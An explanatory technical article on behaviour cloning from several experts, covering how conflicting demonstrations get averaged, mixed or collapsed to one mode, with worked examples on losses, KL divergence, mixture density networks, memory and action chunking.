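# Behaviour cloning from several experts: when distinct strategies are averaged, mixed or reduced to one

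## What is behaviour cloning, and how do good experts come to contradict each other?

Behaviour cloning builds a controller by copying people. While someone who can already do a task performs it, a computer logs each situation and the person's action. A learning program then fits a rule that gives similar actions in similar situations. Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, coined the phrase in 1993 (Bratko, 1997, *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*). Suc and Bratko (1999) think Donaldson was probably the first to carry out the idea, in 1964. Engineers now use the method to train robot arms, driving systems and, under another name, language models.

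Behaviour cloning is appealing because skilled people are bad at explaining their skill. Bratko describes two students who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. They spent about a week trying to write their technique down as a program, but no version completed the task. One of them later ran a learning program on recordings of his control and got several controllers that worked, though by then he also knew what system he was controlling, which he had not known at first.

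Cloning is harder when the recordings come from several people, or from one person whose behaviour varies, because the data may contain two good actions for the same situation. Depending on the training method, the clone may average them into an action that nobody took, reproduce both in proportion to how often each appears, or keep only one.

### Three pilots and three autopilots

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues encountered this problem early, in *Learning to Fly* (1992). They modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's actions and wanted to turn the logs into an autopilot, which had to follow a strictly defined flight plan.

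*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) recounts the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, level out, turn right towards a landmark, turn back left, line up with the runway, descend and land. Each flight produced up to 1,000 control actions, and all the flights together produced about 90,000 events. Each event paired the control settings with the aircraft's state, such as its airspeed, altitude and heading.

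The researchers divided the flights into seven stages. For each stage they used a program called C4.5 to build four decision trees, which are nested sets of if-then tests. One tree set the elevators (which tip the nose up or down), one the rollers (which bank the aircraft), one the thrust and one the flaps. A take-off tree from one pilot's data amounts to a rule to pull back on the stick, once the aircraft is moving, until the nose has risen past a certain angle. The researchers converted the trees into code and used it to fly the simulator.

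The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot instead of pooling all 90 flights, because each pilot can fly the same plan in a different way. Bain and Sammut give the example of straight and level flight. A pilot can hold altitude with the throttle, because higher speed increases lift, so an aircraft with a level nose can still climb. A pilot can also hold altitude with the elevators, by regularly tipping the nose up or down. Bain and Sammut call the throttle the preferred method, but either one keeps the aircraft level. The data preparation also depended on the pilot, because C4.5 needed discrete labels and the researchers chose the ranges for those labels by looking at how often each pilot used each setting.

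The structure of the autopilot gives another reason to keep the logs separate. Its four trees affected each other only through the state of the aircraft. In a turn, for example, the roller tree banked the aircraft and the elevator tree reacted to the bank. This works if both trees are learned from one pilot who flew in one way. But suppose one pilot holds altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, and the trees are learned from their pooled logs. When the altitude sags, the thrust tree may copy the pilot who leaves the throttle alone while the elevator tree copies the pilot who leaves the elevators alone. The aircraft would then get neither correction, or with the opposite combination, it would get both.

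### Policies, strategies and modes

A *policy* is a rule or model that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. The decision trees of 1992 were policies that gave one action at a time. A *demonstration* is one recorded run of the task, stored as a sequence of situations with the expert's action in each. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answer) in which the input is the situation and the right answer is the expert's action. Bratko notes that people who use the method usually treat these pairs as an unordered set of examples. They justify this by assuming that the state of the system fully determines the action. Much of the difficulty with several experts comes from cases where that assumption is false.

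A *strategy* is one coherent way of doing the whole task, such as holding altitude with the throttle. Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, observes that people who repeat a task settle on a strategy that works well enough and change it only when new circumstances or requirements force them to.

When experts follow different strategies, their actions in the same situation can form separate clusters, called *modes*. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines these formally. In a situation *s*, all of the expert's possible actions fall inside a finite number of sets, C₁(*s*) to C_K(*s*), and the distance between any two sets is greater than zero. The expert's behaviour in that situation is unimodal if K(*s*) is 1 and *multimodal* if it is 2 or more. (This meaning is unrelated to "multimodal" systems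 that combine images, text and sound.) K depends on *s*, so a driver can have one mode on an empty straight road and two at a fork.

The gap between the sets is the important part of that definition, because experts never repeat themselves exactly, and variation within one way of doing a task doesn't make a second mode. *From Noise to Control* (2026) plots the paths of a robot's gripper over many demonstrations of opening a drawer, closing one and picking up a cup. The paths fall into distinct ways of doing each task, but they also vary within each way, more so on the real robot than in simulation.

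The two are hard to tell apart in real data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) tries a rough measure. It sorts the recorded situations into ten clusters and the actions into ten clusters, then checks how often the situations in one cluster go with that cluster's most common type of action. A score of 1 means they always do, and 0.1 means the actions are spread at random. A simulated picking task scored 0.63, and a task in which a robot hand rotates an object scored 0.30. The low score suggests that similar situations led to different actions, but a single broad spread of actions would also score low, as would clusters so coarse that they group situations that call for different actions.

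A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains such a model further on example answers, raising the probability of each piece of the answer given the question and the text so far. This is behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next piece is the action.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system with a score, called the reward, instead of examples to copy. The system tries different behaviours and receives a reward for each attempt. Training then makes the behaviours that received higher rewards more likely.

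### Where the contradictions come from

Datres and colleagues give three reasons why the same observation may come with several valid actions: experts have different styles, some choices are equally good, and the observation leaves out some factors that influenced the expert. In real datasets, actions also differ because people make mistakes and some are less skilled than others.

**Equally good choices.** The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that a robot can pick up by its handle or by its rim, both of which are valid grasps. Demonstrations can contradict each other even if nobody prefers either grasp, and one operator who picks up the cup a hundred times may well use both. Sometimes the contradiction comes from the robot's geometry. Datres and colleagues point to inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. Many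 points have two or more solutions (roughly, elbow up and elbow down). Keeping only one solution in the data would make the data consistent, but the robot might need another when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that one out.

**Personal style.** Like the pilots, people learning to operate a simulated crane developed different styles, Urbančič found. Six volunteers practised for 200 trials each, roughly eight to ten hours, unsupervised and unable to watch one another. They did not know that they were operating a crane. All six eventually managed the task, but they differed remarkably in speed, reliability and strategy. Some operators worked fast and failed more often, while others were slow, conservative and reliable. The fast ones accepted large swings of the load and had to balance it very delicately at the end.

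The volunteers then compared notes and did 50 more trials. One man cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds after learning one number he had not known, with his strategy otherwise unchanged. A woman who had not yet settled on a consistent strategy did not improve, and she reported confusion when she tried to combine her own method with someone else's instructions. Six people is a small group, but her situation resembles that of a learning program trained on pooled logs.

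Style can also show up in habits that people wouldn't call strategies. In *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) had people crack a toy egg with two remote-controlled robot arms. Although the setting was the same, each user tended to work in a distinct part of the space. A style stays with the person, unlike the choice between handle and rim. If the data includes each demonstrator's name, a learner can use the names to separate much of it, as the flight-simulator team did by hand.

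An expert may act on information that the record lacks. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car approaching an intersection, where the camera image is the same whether the driver is about to turn left, turn right or go straight on. It models the expert's action as a = E(o, h), where *o* is the observation and *h* is the driver's internal state, including the destination. An ordinary clone receives only *o*.

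Each driver in such a dataset chooses the right action for their destination, whereas in the cup example either action would do. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a clone could learn to make every turn safely and still be useless as a chauffeur, because it would choose its turns arbitrarily. They therefore recorded a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", with each demonstration, and gave the clone a command when it drove. This removes much of the contradiction between demonstrations.

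The same problem had appeared in a much older system, a neural network that Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van along roads. *ALVINN* describes how he trained it on computer-generated road images. At a fork, the network could output two widely different directions at once, one for each branch, and the steering often swung back and forth between them.

Missing information can be less obvious than a destination. Bratko remarks that an operator pursues one goal for a while and then switches to another, and that the current goal exists only in the operator's head. In the flight simulator, pilots took at least a second to respond to sudden events, and they often acted on where they expected the aircraft to be. The researchers therefore paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier, but Bain and Sammut admit that there was no way to know what the pilot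 had responded to. With remote-controlled robots, the operator may also see something different from what the policy observes. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) argues that demonstrations must be consistent with respect to what the policy observes, not only what the operator sees.

**Error and uneven skill.** Robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations, includes 50 demonstrations per task from each of six people. Its creators labelled two of these people Better, two Okay and two Worse, based on their experience. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated task where the robot has to place a square nut on a rod, the Worse pair's demonstrations last on average 1.93 times as long as the Better pair's. Thirteen of the Worse pair's 100 demonstrations exceed the 25 seconds that robomimic normally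 allows a policy.

Good operators also make mistakes. Bain and Sammut say that any trainer's flight log contains many spurious actions, which come from inconsistency and from corrections after a lapse of attention. Simplifying the decision trees seemed to remove many of these actions, so the clone flew very smoothly. Michie and others called this the "clean-up effect".

These cases can look much the same in the data, as one recorded situation with two clusters of actions, and some automatic methods confuse them. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) tested ways of finding bad demonstrations in a set where people had also grasped an object from different sides. One method, BED, grouped the left and right versions together and kept the erroneous demonstrations apart. Other methods split the two valid versions into separate clusters, just as they split off the bad ones. A filter built on those methods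 might discard a valid strategy because it was less common.

The categories also overlap. Whether the fast crane operators had a different style or less skill depends on how serious a failed lift is, which can't be determined from the recordings.

### An obstacle with two sides

A small example lets us compare what different kinds of training do with such data. A vehicle is heading straight for an obstacle, with plenty of room on both sides. The driver steers left (−1) in 60% of the demonstrations and right (+1) in the other 40%. Going straight ahead (0) would cause a crash, and no driver in the data does it.

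All the drivers are competent, both sides are equally safe, and the recorded situation doesn't include a name, a destination or anything else that indicates which way a given driver will go. The 60% could arise because each driver goes left on some days and right on others, or because six drivers in ten always go left and the other four always go right. At a single obstacle, the pooled record is the same in both cases.

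## Does the clone learn the average, the median or a mixture of its experts?

Training adjusts a policy to minimise a penalty, the *loss*, over the recorded examples. At the obstacle, where the drivers split 60/40 between left (−1) and right (+1), a policy that outputs a single steering value must use the same value, *m*, for all of them. The best *m* depends on the loss.

### One steering value for every driver

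*Squared error* is the square of the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. Its average at the obstacle is 0.6(*m* + 1)² + 0.4(*m* − 1)² = (*m* + 0.2)² + 0.96. This is smallest when *m* is −0.2, the mean of the drivers' actions. The remaining 0.96 is the variance of those actions and does not depend on *m*. Steering at −0.2 drifts slightly left, too little to clear the obstacle, so the clone crashes.

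Bishop (1994) proves this in general in *Mixture Density Networks*. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, squared error splits into the same two parts: the gap between the network's output and the *conditional mean* (the average of the recorded actions in that situation), and the variance around that mean, which doesn't depend on the network. More data and better training therefore bring the clone closer to the average, even when the average action would cause a crash.

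*Absolute error* uses the plain distance. For any *m* between −1 and +1, its average is 1 + 0.2*m*, which is lowest at −1. Moving *m* slightly to the left brings it closer to every driver on its left and further from every driver on its right, so the average error falls as long as more than half of the drivers are to the left of *m*. It is lowest at the *median*, the middle value when all the actions are in order. Here the median is −1, so the clone passes safely on the left.

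| Steering value | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (left) | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| −0.2 (the mean) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 (straight ahead) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| +1 (right) | 2.40 | 1.20 |

Under squared error, driving straight at the obstacle scores better than copying the majority exactly.

The median is safe here partly because the drivers split unevenly. If they split evenly, the average absolute error is 1 for every steering value from −1 to +1, including straight ahead. A policy with several controls has a further problem, because minimising absolute error gives a separate median for each control. Suppose three pilots each correct a loss of altitude with a different control. For each control, two of the three pilots do nothing, so all three medians are zero and the clone makes no correction.

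*Cross-entropy* applies when the policy outputs a probability for each action on a list. The loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. If the policy gives left a probability of *p*, the average loss is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*). Its slope is zero when 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6, so the clone learns the drivers' proportions. With natural logarithms, overconfidence raises the average loss from 0.67 at *p* = 0.6 to 1.85 at *p* = 0.99.

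This result is also an average. Bishop writes each category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so left would be (1, 0) and right (0, 1). The average of the drivers' labels is then (0.6, 0.4), and the same prediction minimises both squared error on these labels and cross-entropy. The form of the output matters because averaging labels gives a set of probabilities, whereas averaging steering values gives another steering value.

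### Why squared error assumes a single mode

A *Gaussian* is the bell curve, with a centre and a width. Suppose a policy outputs the centre *m* of a Gaussian whose width σ is fixed. The negative logarithm of the probability density at the expert's action *a* is then (*a* − *m*)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. So when the model is a single Gaussian of fixed width, minimising squared error is the same as *maximum likelihood*. Maximum likelihood means choosing the model that makes the recorded actions most probable.

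Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, use this equivalence to explain why regression produces averages. Liu adds that a network may compute complicated features of the situation and still have an output that can represent only one mode, in which case making the network bigger only gives it a more complicated mean.

Letting the policy learn its variance σ² doesn't solve the problem either. Bishop shows that the best σ² is the squared error left after training, which is 0.96 at the obstacle. The result is a wide bell curve that peaks at −0.2, where nobody drove. If every steering value between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle, about 38% of the actions sampled from this curve crash. Squared error depends only on the mean and the variance, so it is the same for these drivers as for a group whose steering really does follow that curve.

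### When the average of good actions is a bad action

A set of actions is *convex* if every point on the straight line between any two of its members is also in the set, so any average of its members is too. The safe steering values at the obstacle don't form a convex set, because some values between left and right cause a crash.

On an empty road, some drivers may keep slightly left of the middle of the lane and others slightly right. Their average is the middle, which is safe, and it has less jitter than any one driver's steering. In the University of Edinburgh lecture *Learning with Distal Teachers*, Vijayakumar compares learning networks to lookup tables that average all the outputs for the same input to eliminate noise. When an input has several right answers, Vijayakumar adds, this works only if those answers form a convex set.

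Two clusters in the recordings are therefore not enough to show that averaging will do harm. Convexity depends on which actions would have worked, including ones no expert took. Some pilots, for example, hold altitude with the throttle and others with the elevators. A regression policy trained on equal amounts of data from both would apply roughly half of each correction, which no pilot did. If the effects of the two corrections add together, the aircraft would still return to its altitude.

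Researchers met the harmful case early in *inverse problems*, which involve working back from a result to a cause. One example is inverse kinematics, which can have both elbow-up and elbow-down solutions. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, credits Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) with pointing out that non-convexity sets a lower limit on the error of any method that fits the joint angles directly by least squares.

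Jordan and Rumelhart proposed measuring the error at the hand instead. They build a model that predicts the hand's position from the joint angles, then use it to turn an error in position into corrections to the angles. An average of two good postures now incurs a large loss, because it puts the hand in the wrong place. But the method needs a known target and a model of what each action leads to, and behaviour cloning has only the experts' actions.

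Bishop measured the error caused by averaging on a simulated arm with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 units long. He trained networks on 1,000 random postures to give the joint angles for a desired hand position. Where both elbow postures could reach a position, their average was always a straight arm, so the hand landed on the outer edge of its reach. The best network had a root-mean-square error of 0.0578, nearly 6% of the arm's full length. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units all performed about equally well.

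### What a model does when it is too simple

A single bell curve can't represent two clusters, so training can only find the least bad fit. *KL divergence* is the usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions. From a distribution *p* to a distribution *q*, it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *a*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping *p* and *q* changes the value, because the distribution that comes first supplies the weights.

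Cross-entropy is the KL divergence from the data to the model, KL(data ‖ model), plus a constant that depends only on the data (0.67 at the obstacle), so ordinary behaviour cloning minimises this divergence. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything an expert did. Giving probability to actions that no expert took increases the divergence only because it leaves less for the experts' actions. The best fit therefore covers every mode, along with whatever lies between them if the model can't leave a gap.

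With KL(model ‖ data), a simple model instead fits best when it concentrates on one mode. The divergence is infinite if the model ever takes an action that no expert took, but leaving out one of the experts' actions increases it relatively little.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example. An expert takes action *a* half the time, action *b* half the time, and never *c*. The learner can choose only a policy that always takes *a*, one that always takes *b*, or a mixed policy that takes all three actions. Suppose the mixed policy takes *a* 10% of the time, *b* 10% and *c* 80%.

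- From data to model, the mixed policy has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61. Always taking *a* has an infinite divergence, because the expert sometimes takes *b*.
- From model to data, always taking *a* has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The mixed policy has an infinite divergence, because the expert never takes *c*.

Behaviour cloning's measure therefore ranks a policy that is wrong 80% of the time above one that perfectly copies half of what the expert did.

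Ke and colleagues conclude that minimising the KL divergence from model to data is safer when one good strategy is enough. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) makes the same choice, so its learner may show less variety than the expert but should stay close to situations that the expert demonstrated.

The KL divergence penalises dropping a mode, although *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, describes such a collapse as free of penalty. At the obstacle, a policy that always goes left has a KL divergence to the data of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, while one that always goes right has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Going left fits the data better, but a learner that starts close to the right-hand cluster may settle there because every small step away makes the fit worse. Ke and colleagues likewise say that the chosen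 side depends on both where training starts and the proportions in the data.

The direction matters only because the model is too simple to represent the 60/40 split. A policy that can represent it exactly brings both divergences to zero at 60/40. *TMPO* uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that if KL from data to model is below δ, no action's probability is off by more than √(δ/2). With δ at 0.02, for example, left would have a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. *TMPO* presents this as an advantage of that direction, but the same inequality holds for the other one, so a model that gets close to zero in either direction still goes both left and right.

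Minimising KL from model to data is also harder in practice. A learner can estimate KL from data to model, up to a constant, from recorded actions alone. Estimating the reverse requires the probability that the expert would have taken the model's actions, which recordings don't directly show. Ke and colleagues estimate this with a second network or by asking the expert during training, and they warn that a good estimate may need exponentially many samples. They tested two-mode experts on the three-action choice and a grid of nine squares. For larger simulated bodies, they used demonstrations from a trained program with only one mode. There is therefore little evidence that their method would pick one human strategy cleanly in a realistic task.

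In *ABC*, Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) got a clone to pick one mode with another method, Adversarial Behavioral Cloning. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the experts' recorded actions from other actions, which are random at first and later include the policy's own. The policy learns to output the action that the discriminator scores as most like an expert's. An action halfway between two modes gets a low score because the experts never took it.

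Hudson and colleagues compared ordinary cloning with the adversarial version on a simulated point that starts in the bottom left corner of a square and can go to the top left or the bottom right. Touching a black square in the centre ends the run, so the point has to commit to one target at the outset. They recorded 1,000 runs to each target. When trained on runs to only one target, ordinary cloning scored 758 or 779, depending on the target, and the adversarial version scored 778 or 751. When trained on all 2,000 runs, ordinary cloning scored only 0.22, while the adversarial version scored 758.

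The adversarial clone behaved like a learner that minimises KL from model to data, but Hudson and colleagues leave the exact relation between the two open. They also chose tasks that would show the method's strengths. The ordinary clone had a Gaussian output, so we can't tell from this result how ordinary cloning would have done with an output that could represent both targets.

### Learning the mixture

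Bishop's remedy was to change the output and keep maximum likelihood. His *mixture density network* outputs several bell curves for each situation, each with a weight, a centre and a width:

*p*(*a* | *s*) = Σ αᵢ(*s*) · *N*(*a*; μᵢ(*s*), σᵢ(*s*)²).

Here *N* is a Gaussian, and αᵢ, μᵢ and σᵢ are the weight, centre and width of curve *i*. The weights add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the recorded action. If the drivers' steering varies a little around −1 and +1, two curves are enough, with centres near −1 and +1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On the robot arm, a network with two curves reduced the error from 0.0578 to 0.0053.

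The weights, and therefore the number of modes, can change with the situation. In a smaller problem with one input and one output, Bishop used data in which some inputs had one right answer and others had three. A network with three curves gave nearly all the weight to one curve for inputs with one answer, and similar weights to all three curves for inputs with three.

The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, and it should be at least the largest number of modes in any situation. A few extra curves seem to do little harm. Bishop got almost identical results with three curves and with five, and the network can give a spare curve almost no weight. Many current robot policies represent mixtures in other ways, such as diffusion.

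### Drawing one action from the mixture

The policy still has to choose one action from these probabilities. *Sampling* picks an action at random according to the probabilities, so the vehicle goes left on about 60% of its approaches and right on the rest. Taking the mean of the mixture gives −0.2, which causes the same crash as training with squared error. Taking the most probable action sends the vehicle left every time.

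Ghahramani compared these choices on a simulated arm with three joints and a total length of 2.5. He fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussians to 1,000 examples and used it in three ways. Taking the mean of the whole mixture gave a root-mean-square error of 1.128, hardly better than the 1.211 of an ordinary network trained on squared error. Sampling from the mixture gave 0.247, and taking the mean of only the most probable Gaussian gave 0.134. The mixture had therefore captured good solutions, and the large error in the first case came from averaging them. Sampling probably did a little worse than picking one Gaussian because random draws also reproduce the spread within each Gaussian.

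Always taking the most probable action can eliminate a strategy from the clone's behaviour even though training preserved it. The driver policy assigns a 40% probability to turning right, but under this rule it would turn left on every approach.

"Most probable" is also ambiguous when actions are continuous. It can mean the highest point of the density or the centre of the curve with the most weight, and these can be on different sides. Suppose the drivers who go left vary three times as much as those who go right. The left curve has more weight (0.6 against 0.4), but it is three times as wide, so its peak is half as high as the right curve's. For tasks with separate branches, Bishop suggests taking the centre of the curve with the most weight. This choice is less sensitive to a curve that is artificially narrow because it was fitted to little data.

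*Temperature* allows settings between sampling and always taking the most probable action. For a list of actions, it changes each probability *pᵢ* to

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The squares of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.36 and 0.16, so 60/40 becomes about 69/31. At 0.1 it is about 98/2, and as *T* approaches zero the policy always goes left. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, to about 55/45 at *T* = 2. No temperature makes right more common than left, and none brings back an action to which the policy gives a probability of zero.

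## Can a mixture of strategies hold together over a whole task?

A clone that samples from the drivers' 60/40 split passes a single obstacle safely every time. A longer task requires many choices, some of which only work in combination.

Suppose the vehicle has to pass three gates in a row, each with a post in the middle and an opening on either side. The vehicle tows a cable, which snags if the vehicle passes one gate on the left and another on the right. Six drivers in ten pass every gate on the left and the other four pass every gate on the right, so all of them succeed. The clone receives only the image from a forward-facing camera, which doesn't show the cable. The road narrows to a single lane before each gate, so the view is the same whichever side the vehicle took at the previous gate.

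A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Trained on these drivers, it learns to go left with a probability of 0.6 at every gate, which matches the data exactly. But it draws a side afresh each time, so its chance of taking the same side three times is

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28.

In the other 72% of runs the cable snags, which never happened in the demonstrations. With ten gates, the clone would succeed in about 0.6% of runs. More data would not help, because the clone already achieves the lowest possible loss for a policy that receives only this image. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises success at three gates to 36%. Always taking the most probable action raises it to 100%, but the vehicle then never goes right.

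Robots switch strategies mid-task too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in a simulated kitchen that could do its chores in any order. It headed for a light switch, then abruptly changed course towards a knob and collided. Another robot, which had to push a T-shaped block into place, jittered between two good ways of doing so until its time ran out.

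In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 simulated demonstrations of a robot arm pushing two blocks into two squares. The scripted demonstrator randomly chose which block to approach first and which square to push each block into. One older cloning method reached a first block in 98% of runs, but reached the second in only 4% and never got both blocks into the squares. Shafiullah and colleagues observed that the older methods either kept switching between modes or soon drifted into situations unlike the training data, so switching explains only part of the failure.

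### What a memoryless clone gets right

The clone at the gates fails because its observation leaves out the cable's position. If the observation includes everything that matters, a memoryless clone of several experts does as well, on average, as the experts.

To state this exactly, let the *state* be everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. At the start of each run, we pick expert *i* with probability *wᵢ*, and that expert does the whole run. Let *dᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times that expert *i* takes action *a* in state *s* during a run. A visit at step *t* counts as γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The pooled frequencies are then *d*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *wᵢ dᵢ*(*s*, *a*), and *d*(*s*) is their sum over all actions. The clone takes each action in proportion to its pooled frequency:

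π(*a* | *s*) = *d*(*s*, *a*) / *d*(*s*).

If the experts are also memoryless, this is the same as averaging their policies in each state, with expert *i* weighted by *wᵢ dᵢ*(*s*), how often that expert's runs visit the state.

The claim is that this clone reproduces the pooled frequencies *d*(*s*, *a*) when it acts on its own. The proof counts arrivals. Every visit to a state *s*′ is either the start of a run or follows an action in some earlier state, so for each expert, and therefore for the pool,

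*d*(*s*′) = *p*₀(*s*′) + γ Σ *d*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Here *p*₀ is the probability of starting in *s*′, *P* is the probability that an action leads there, and the sum runs over all earlier states and actions. The clone's visits satisfy the same equation. If there were two solutions, their difference would satisfy the equation without *p*₀. The right-hand side would then shrink the total size of the difference to at most γ times its value, so the difference must be zero. The clone therefore visits every state, and takes each action there, as often as the pool does.

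If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the expected return (the discounted total reward of a run) is Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*). The clone's expected return is therefore the weighted average of the experts' returns.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a more general version that also covers infinite sets of states and actions. The experts may use memory within a run but can't carry it from one run to the next. The discount can be 1 if the expected number of visits stays finite, as it does when every run ends after a limited number of steps. With a discount γ below 1, training should weight each example from step *t* by γᵗ, because unweighted counts introduce a bias when the experts use memory. The result assumes that the clone has learned the proportions perfectly.

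Weighting each expert by how often they visit a state matters. Suppose two experts reach a fork where one always goes left and the other always goes right. All the recordings from the left-hand road come from the first expert, so the clone copies only that expert there. Training on pooled recordings applies this weighting automatically. If a designer instead averaged the two policies equally in every state, half of the clone's behaviour on the left-hand road would come from the second expert, who may never have driven on it.

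The clone passes each gate on the left in 60% of its runs, as the drivers do. Matching these frequencies doesn't show how often the clone succeeds, because whether the cable snags depends on several choices together. If the observation also showed which side the cable was on, the clone would succeed every time.

Even when the result applies, the clone's runs can look quite different from the experts'. Suppose an expert always pauses for exactly ten steps before moving on, and the state doesn't show how long the pause has lasted. The clone sees ten recorded pauses for every move, so at each step it pauses with probability 10/11. It waits ten steps on average, like the expert, but in about 9% of runs it doesn't wait at all, and in about 6% it waits 30 steps or more. Laroche and colleagues use a similar example to show that equal frequencies don't imply equal runs.

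The spread of returns can change as well. If half the experts earn a point at each of two junctions and half earn nothing, every demonstration scores two or zero. A memoryless clone can also score one, although its average return is the same.

### Giving the clone a memory

If the clone also receives the side it took at the previous gate, it can keep to one strategy for a whole run. It still goes left at the first gate in 60% of runs. At the second and third gates, every driver in the data who had gone left went left again, so the clone does too. It succeeds in every run and keeps both strategies in their original proportions.

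A clone that receives the full history can match how often the experts produce each whole run, as well as how often they choose each action. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything that came before. If the clone learns these step probabilities exactly, it never combines choices that no expert combined. This assumes that the experts knew nothing about the world that is hidden from the clone.

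Shafiullah and colleagues measured the effect of history by removing it from their own method. Performance fell to 65% of its previous level in a simulated driving task, 88% in a kitchen task and 95% in the block-pushing task. The drop may have been smallest in block pushing because the arm's position already shows which block it is heading for.

Longer histories make it more likely that the clone receives an input unlike anything in its training data. They can also cause *causal confusion*, in which the clone relies on something that merely accompanied the expert's action. For example, a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a clone may learn to repeat its last action and ignore the road. In one version of the task with the T-shaped block, Zeng and colleagues found that longer histories made performance substantially worse.

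### Committing to several actions at once

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts together and the robot carries out before the next prediction. If one chunk covers all three gates, the clone draws left-left-left with probability 0.6 or right-right-right with probability 0.4, and it succeeds either way. If a chunk covers only two gates, the clone draws again at the third, and its chance of success is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

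Predicting actions in a chunk works only if the clone learns which actions go together. A policy that predicted a separate 60/40 split for each gate in the chunk would still succeed only 28% of the time. A regression policy would steer at −0.2 at all three gates and hit the first post.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which helped popularise chunks in robotics, gives two reasons for using them. A policy that predicts chunks of *k* actions makes one decision where it would otherwise make *k*, so small errors have fewer chances to build up. Chunks also make it easier to copy pauses, which are hard for a policy that predicts one step at a time. For example, a chunk that starts just before a ten-step pause and covers all of it reproduces the pause exactly.

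The disadvantage is that the robot can't respond to anything that happens during a chunk. Suppose a gust of wind pushes it off its line between two gates. It will hit the post of the next gate unless the chunk ends in time for it to take a new observation and correct the error.

| How the clone decides | Success with no gusts | Gust in 20% of gaps | Gust in 50% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate at a time, no memory | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
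| First two gates together | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| All three gates together | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| One gate at a time, remembering its last side | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best chunk length for a clone without memory depends on how often something unexpected happens. Adding memory lets the clone keep to its plan and still react to unexpected events.

Zeng and colleagues tested this trade-off on four simulated tasks. Their policies received the last two observations and predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many of these the robot carried out before the next prediction. An intermediate number worked best with human demonstrations, but carrying out one action at a time worked best when the demonstrations came from programs whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. In the kitchen task, the researchers had to give the policy the demonstrator's chosen order of chores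 as an extra input, since the scene didn't reveal it.

They then added hidden plans, delays and repeated alignment movements to the program that demonstrated a furniture-assembly task. Carrying out several actions at a time was again an advantage. When these policies made a new prediction after every few actions, they often repeated the alignment movements without ever picking up or inserting the table leg. Three rounds of extra training on corrections did not stop this, because the corrections came from the same program and also depended on its history.

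These experiments suggest that chunks largely make up for missing memory, though accumulated errors also matter. With only 100 demonstrations, the furniture policy did best with chunks of four actions even when the demonstrator had no hidden history. Zeng and colleagues discuss a conflicting result from Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that long chunks helped on another task with a demonstrator without hidden history. They suggest that Zhang and colleagues may have had too little data, or that keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that succeeded about 70% of the time introduced a hidden dependence on the past. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Zeng and colleagues did not separately test experts who follow different strategies, so the link to pooled experts rests partly on observed failures, such as the robot that changed course in the kitchen.

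As predicted, policies that received longer histories did best with fewer actions at a time. In the furniture task, with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions fell from six for a policy that received two observations to one or two for a policy that received 16 or 20.

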